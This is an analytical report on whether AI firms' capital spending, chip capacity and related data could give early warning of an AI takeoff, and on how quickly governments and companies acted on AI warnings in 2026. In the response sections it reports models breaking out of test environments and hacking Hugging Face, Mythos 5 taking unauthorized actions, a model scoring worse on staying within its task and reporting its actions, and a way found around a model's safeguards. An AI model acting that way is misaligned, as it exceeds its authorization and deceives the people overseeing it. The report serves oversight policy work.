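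His estimate changed a lot as he added detail.

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate with human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, still without help from AI | 12 years |
| AI also speeds up research and economic growth | 5 years |
| Smaller distances where AGI turns out to be easy to train | 4 years |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

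Rising spending helps drive this takeoff. Companies spend more on software research, hardware research and training runs, and they can afford to spend still more as AI makes the economy grow. But some of the early speed comes from giving the largest training run a bigger share of existing chips. In the simple estimate, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while that share is rising and 2.5-fold a year afterward.

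Davidson also starts measuring takeoff late for a warning system, when AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. He estimated that such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. That is almost 14 times what the big four expect to spend on capital in 2026, so a great deal of spending would probably come before that point.

Davidson's three-year estimate was uncertain. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, such as abrupt progress and delays in deploying AI, he gave a 20% chance to a takeoff of under ten months and a 10% chance to one of over 20 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares his forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope but is still terrifying. The median date for AGI in Davidson's report, 2043, now looks outdated compared with the November 2026 forecasts.

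### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. AI can write better software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots.

| Loop | Time for one turn | Possible gain in effective compute | Chance that it can sustain accelerating progress alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 10 trillion times | 50% |
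| Chip technology | Many months, to make enough of the new chips | 1 million times | 65% |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 100,000 times, using only resources on Earth | 80% |

The chance of acceleration rises to 75% with the software and chip technology loops working together, and to 90% with all three loops. These odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

The hardware loops have better odds partly because, historically, a doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of computation per dollar. In chip production, if robots can build everything needed to make robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, unless raw materials run short.

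Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI labs can watch their own staff do it. Chip engineers pass on much of their knowledge in person and must test their ideas on physical hardware, and chip production needs advanced robots, which have improved slowly. A company in a hurry would therefore start with software and turn to hardware as the software gains ran out. If so, the spending delay is positive even in a slow takeoff.

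The middle loop's time depends on how quickly factories can replace the existing stock of chips. They can start making a new design within weeks, but the design matters little until there are a lot of the new chips. Because Nvidia's AI revenue had been doubling about every 12 months, Davidson and colleagues estimated that it would take about 12 months to make as many chips as already existed. Growth has been faster recently. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, matching the existing stock takes

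12 months / log₂(2.6) ≈ 9 months

A company could shorten this by putting a larger share of the new chips into its biggest training runs.

Unlike the software loop, the chip technology loop needs factories to adopt new processes and produce new chips in bulk, which means placing orders with companies such as TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. The chip production loop needs new factories and the mines, power supplies and robots that serve them. Outsiders can photograph much of this, and many of the suppliers publish accounts. The suppliers are also spread across Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so one American company couldn't easily keep an expansion secret.

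The chip technology loop may have started, though with a lot of human help. Parekh reported in November 2026, citing The Information, that Anthropic had told investors its 15-person chip design team was using Claude for engineering work. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip with help from its own models.

### Investment that comes before automation

In the feedback loops, AI improves first and companies buy hardware afterward. In Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025), the spending can come first. Spending on chips and research produces more effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation makes the economy grow, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

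A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions. It knows exactly how much compute each further step of automation will take, and chooses the spending path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. Expanding quickly costs extra, so the planner has a reason to begin early. In the results, investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025, and most of this investment comes before AI produces much of value.

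If real companies planned with perfect foresight, the spending delay would be strongly negative and capital spending would give years of warning. But spending would jump when they learned what AI could eventually do and needn't change when the takeoff began, so the data wouldn't show clearly when the takeoff started.

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an optional part of the model that treats this more realistically by letting the planner be unsure whether automation will continue or level off. For example, the planner might give equal odds to full automation and to a permanent halt at 30% of tasks. Once AI automates more than 30%, the planner knows that full automation is possible and has a reason to invest much more. That rise in spending would be a response to evidence about AI's abilities, which is what an outside observer would most like to detect.

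The size of the investment is the weakest part of GATE. Under the default settings, AI investment immediately rises to about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 60 times the big four's capital spending that year.

The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. Bringing full automation forward even slightly would be worth trillions. Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more cautious. Assuming that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed the initial investment. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go reduced it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual investment. They list other possible explanations for the gap, including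 fear of regulation and heavy taxes, but say they can't identify the main one.

The planner is an obvious possible problem, because real companies compete with each other, need lenders and may not believe that full automation is coming. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub pointed out that the planner's solution doesn't represent a market outcome, and that companies racing for a monopoly could invest too much in the short run. We therefore can't use the planner's choices to predict what companies will spend, or even whether they will spend too little.

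Another reviewer, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thought GATE was too slow. In his view, it effectively ignores the possibility that superhuman AI could speed up research or chip factory construction, and its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. Some economists thought it was too fast. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, two podcast hosts joke about their shock at the default forecast of 23% world growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho also consider extremely unlikely. They add that GATE can't represent a software explosion unless the whole economy grows by roughly 1,000% a year, so the model is of little use for judging fast takeoffs.

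The qualitative point still seems right, because investors pay for capacity before it earns anything. The big four's capital spending guidance for 2026 is about 0.7% of world output. If their spending kept growing by 80% a year while world output stayed the same, it would reach 10% of output in about four and a half years.

### Twelve reports in three years

Suppose a takeoff begins on January 1, 2028, when AI starts to speed up its own research substantially, and ends with superintelligence three years later. Each hyperscaler would publish 12 quarterly reports in that time. The first would cover only the end of 2027, before the takeoff began.

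Any change has to stand out from growth that is already fast. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter. Growth may have slowed further within that period, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips.

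An analyst has to compare growth rates for the same measure. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson found that the total stock of chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Someone who compared that with the 2.5-fold growth in new chips could wrongly conclude that the buildup had slowed sharply.

This hypothetical takeoff begins in January 2028. Six months later, in July, growth in new capacity rises from 2.5-fold to fourfold a year. Figures are indexed so that the last quarter of 2027 equals 100.

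| Quarter | On the existing trend | With the takeoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2028 | 250 | 316 | 26% |
| October–December 2029 | 625 | 1,265 | 102% |
| October–December 2030 | 1,563 | 5,060 | 224% |

In the first year, the early signs would appear in guidance, purchase commitments and rental prices. The first capex figures to show faster growth would come out in late October 2028. By the end of the year, new capacity would be only 26% above the trend. That is no more than an ordinary quarter's growth, so deliveries arriving three months early could produce the same figure. Broadcom doubled its shipments of computing power for Google in a single quarter of 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

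The third report with faster growth would come out in late April 2029, 16 months into the takeoff. If capacity data are about as noisy as capex, an analyst would have a roughly 80% chance of having confirmed the change by then. That would leave 20 months to respond. Some of the data centers ordered at the start would be open, and new chip factories would be under construction. By the end of the second year, new capacity would be twice the trend, too much to attribute to early deliveries.

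By the third year the difference would be enormous, but a government that waited for it would have little time left. New chip factories might only just be starting production. Their construction would have been visible long before, but their chips would arrive too late to contribute much to a takeoff of this length. Faster growth in 2028 and 2029 would therefore have to come mainly from better designs and from switching over factory lines that now make chips for phones and laptops. If these couldn't meet the extra demand, prices would rise.

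If action had to come at least a year before superintelligence to help, only the first eight of the 20 months after confirmation would be useful.

Better designs cause another problem, because capex measures dollars and the table measures computing power. With capex growing by about 80% a year and new capacity 2.5-fold, each dollar buys roughly 1.4 times as much computing power as a year earlier. (This is only approximate, since capex also pays for things like warehouses.) Suppose AI-designed chips raised that to 2.2 times. Then

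1.8 × 2.2 ≈ 4

and the whole acceleration in the table could happen with no change in the growth of capex. Even raw computing power can miss some of the progress. Li found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For a takeoff based on better chips, counting chips and testing their performance would give a clearer warning than adding up what companies spent.

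### Rising spending without a takeoff

An acceleration like the one in the table has already happened once without a takeoff. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly capacity additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An analyst who treated fourfold growth as proof of a takeoff would have raised a false alarm that year.

Ordinary demand could cause another surge. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Companies might also be wrong about future demand. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capex at the big four and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that spend more than they take in are relying on future income, and a race for market share could push them to spend too much.

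GATE's farsighted planner also spends heavily before AI earns much, so in the early years a correct bet on automation would look almost the same in the accounts as a mistaken one.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a takeoff began in January 2028. If it did, there is a 70% chance that new capacity reaches twice its trend within two years. If it didn't, strong demand or excessive optimism still produces the same result 25% of the time. Seeing capacity at twice the trend should raise the observer's estimate to about 55%. (These probabilities are invented.) That might justify making preparations and demanding information from the laboratories, but probably not a drastic measure that assumes a takeoff is under way.

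Combining spending with other figures would help.

| Cause of higher spending | Rental prices for chips | Sales to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Stay high | Grow more slowly than spending |
| Ordinary demand | Stay high | Grow along with spending |
| Mistaken expectations | Fall once the new chips are running | Grow more slowly than spending |

These patterns are only tendencies. A laboratory could sell its improved AI as well as use it for research, and a takeoff would then look like ordinary demand. Lenders could also lose patience halfway through a real takeoff, and the resulting fall in orders would look like the end of a bubble.

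Rental prices also take time to reveal a mistake, because they stay high until the extra data centers open. If the first ones opened 8 to 16 months after companies ordered them and prices took another six months to settle, an observer who waited for that would reach a conclusion 14 to 22 months into the takeoff. A three-year takeoff would then have 14 to 22 months left, but an 18-month takeoff might already be over.

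## How quickly governments and companies have acted on AI warnings

An observer who reaches a conclusion halfway through a three-year takeoff still needs someone to act on it. The time this takes, which is the last term of the timing condition, varies widely. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models about a day after a warning from another company. New York's law on the most advanced AI models will have taken about 22 months to come into force after it was introduced as a bill. The federal government was faster mainly because its officials could use an existing power instead of waiting for a new law.

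### The June 2026 export controls

The two models were Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use.

| Date (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| Thursday, June 11, at night | Amazon tells officials that it has found a way around the safeguards |
| Friday, June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
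| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| Tuesday, June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| Wednesday, July 1 | Anthropic begins restoring access |

Most of the June 11–12 times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the last two dates from Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The department used export controls, which restrict what technology foreigners can get. In a letter, it required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or any foreign national, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic complied by turning off both models for all customers.

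Officials acted so fast partly because they spent very little time confirming the evidence, which was disputed. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the reported method had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

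The order came quickly, but it is limited evidence that a takeoff could be stopped. It kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, which may have slowed research a little, but it didn't stop training or prevent American staff from using the models. Cutting off customers could even free chips for research.

Officials also did not spot the problem themselves. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the June 9 release several times and that nobody had objected. Without Amazon's call, the response might have come much later or not at all.

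The department lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had added safeguards. If officials want a company to change something and then check the change, 18 days is probably a better estimate of the time needed than one day.

### What new laws take

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the two best-known state laws on frontier AI. Both mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

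| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Total time | About 12 months | About 22 months |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

California's SB 53 moved faster than its total time suggests, because its author added the main transparency rules only in July 2025, less than six months before they took effect. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the state took almost two years from that bill's introduction to bring rules into effect.

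Legislatures can move faster after a shock. The US Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But everyone could see those attacks, and a jump in purchase commitments would hardly have the same effect on Congress. The AI incidents of summer 2026 were closer to a shock, and by August lawmakers were discussing an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Agencies that can change their own rules aren't always quick. The SEC's proposal on half-yearly reports, for example, has been pending for seven months.

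Once laws like these exist, their deadlines shorten the reporting lag. California should hear of a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, compared with an average lag of about 73 days for capex. However, the reports cover events such as a loss of control that injures someone, so a laboratory that tripled its research speed without an accident would have no incident to report. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of the risks from internal use. These summaries could reveal more, but by default they are due only every three months, no more often than earnings reports.

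### What companies did

Companies can act without new legal powers, and in the second half of 2026 the two leading laboratories did so four times.

| Company | Action | Trigger | Time from trigger to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | Its models hacked another AI company | At most about two and a half weeks |
| Anthropic | Paused some training for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July | At most about five weeks |
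| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Unknown, probably weeks |
| Anthropic | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | A higher internal standard | No trigger date |

The first case began when OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the breach in mid-July, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). By July 30, chief executive Sam Altman had said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Exactly how quickly OpenAI acted isn't known, because it didn't answer when Reuters asked when the slowdown began (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster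 security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In mid-August, some of OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold.

Two and a half weeks understates how long OpenAI took to respond. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed signs for weeks before the breach that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Counting from the first of those signs would add several weeks. The cases listed here also understate typical response times, because they leave out warnings that nobody acted on.

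Anthropic's pause followed two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also reports that OpenAI has since automated part of its response. A new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. This is the fastest of the responses because OpenAI decided in advance when to pause.

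GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorized task and one of whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had released that predecessor earlier in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*), so it probably needed only weeks to test the new model and decide.

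Withholding a model from release protects customers, but a takeoff would depend on how the laboratory uses the model internally. Unless OpenAI also stops its own researchers from using such a model, withholding it has little effect on the pace of research.

### A six-week delay that buys two or three days

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a model. Amodei disclosed the delay on November 30 in an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), and said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models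 to safety-related projects.

The public therefore heard about the delay only after it had begun. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule that out.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about how much the delay hurts Anthropic's competitive position, but that is separate from how long it postpones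 dangerous AI.

A waiting period would do more. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait a set time before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has committed to trying 14 days, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks later | 37 days later |
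| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The first column gives Lifland's estimates, and the second gives those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model. The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait applies to each new model in turn. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland calls his assumptions generous, since they apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time.

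Each of these company actions also binds only the company that takes it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A response that had to cover every leading laboratory would probably take longer than the 2026 cases did, but we can't tell from those cases how much longer.

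### What prompted these actions

Spending data does not appear to have prompted any of these actions. A demonstration by another company prompted the export controls, security incidents prompted the two training pauses, and test results prompted OpenAI to shelve its model. Anthropic based its delay on a judgment about its own standards.

Unlike a spending figure, those kinds of evidence identify a particular model and something it did, so a decision-maker knows what to switch off, even if people dispute the evidence. If Amazon's capex came in 20% above forecast, the Commerce Secretary wouldn't know which laboratory to contact, let alone which model to ask about.

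The June warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A supplier may notice that a laboratory wants far more chips, or is using its existing chips differently, months before either change appears in published accounts. A phone call from a willing supplier could therefore give an earlier warning than the supplier's own quarterly report.

### What a spending figure could justify

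Suppose the hyperscalers' purchase commitments jump by 40% in one quarter, and analysts can't tell whether automated research, ordinary demand or higher memory prices caused it. The table gives rough response times for several actions, based on the 2026 cases where they apply and otherwise on guesswork.

| Action | Response time | Would the figure justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask laboratories and suppliers how they are using their compute | 2 to 4 weeks | Yes |
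| Draft emergency orders and legislation | 1 to 2 months | Yes |
| Pause a training run or a release | Up to 5 weeks | Only with evidence from inside the laboratory |
| Restrict a particular model | 1 to 18 days | No, since the figure doesn't identify a model |
| Pass a new law and bring it into force | 12 to 22 months | Perhaps a reporting law, but hardly a ban |

The first two actions are cheap, and a government can abandon them if the jump turns out to be harmless. A forced pause could cost a laboratory billions of dollars. The export controls show that officials will sometimes impose a drastic measure based on disputed evidence, but in that case they were targeting a specific model and could reverse the order within weeks.

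Officials would therefore usually investigate a spending warning before taking drastic action. They would spend two to four weeks getting answers from the laboratories, and perhaps as long again checking them. If the answers were alarming, a pause or an order might follow one day to five weeks later. The whole process would take about one to three months under existing powers, assuming that the laboratories answer honestly and that officials treat the matter as urgent.

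The opening illustration allowed three months for the response, which is at the cautious end of this range. Its other delays totaled eight months, so the full delay would be 9 to 11 months under existing powers and 20 to 30 months if the response needed a new law. The second total is longer than a one-year takeoff and would take up most of a three-year one.

Governments could shorten the first step by agreeing in advance how they would respond to a given spending figure. For instance, a developer whose purchase commitments doubled within two quarters might have to show an auditor, within 14 days, how it divides its compute between customers and research. A false alarm would mean some paperwork. Such a rule would need a law or the developers' consent, so it would have to be in place before the takeoff began.
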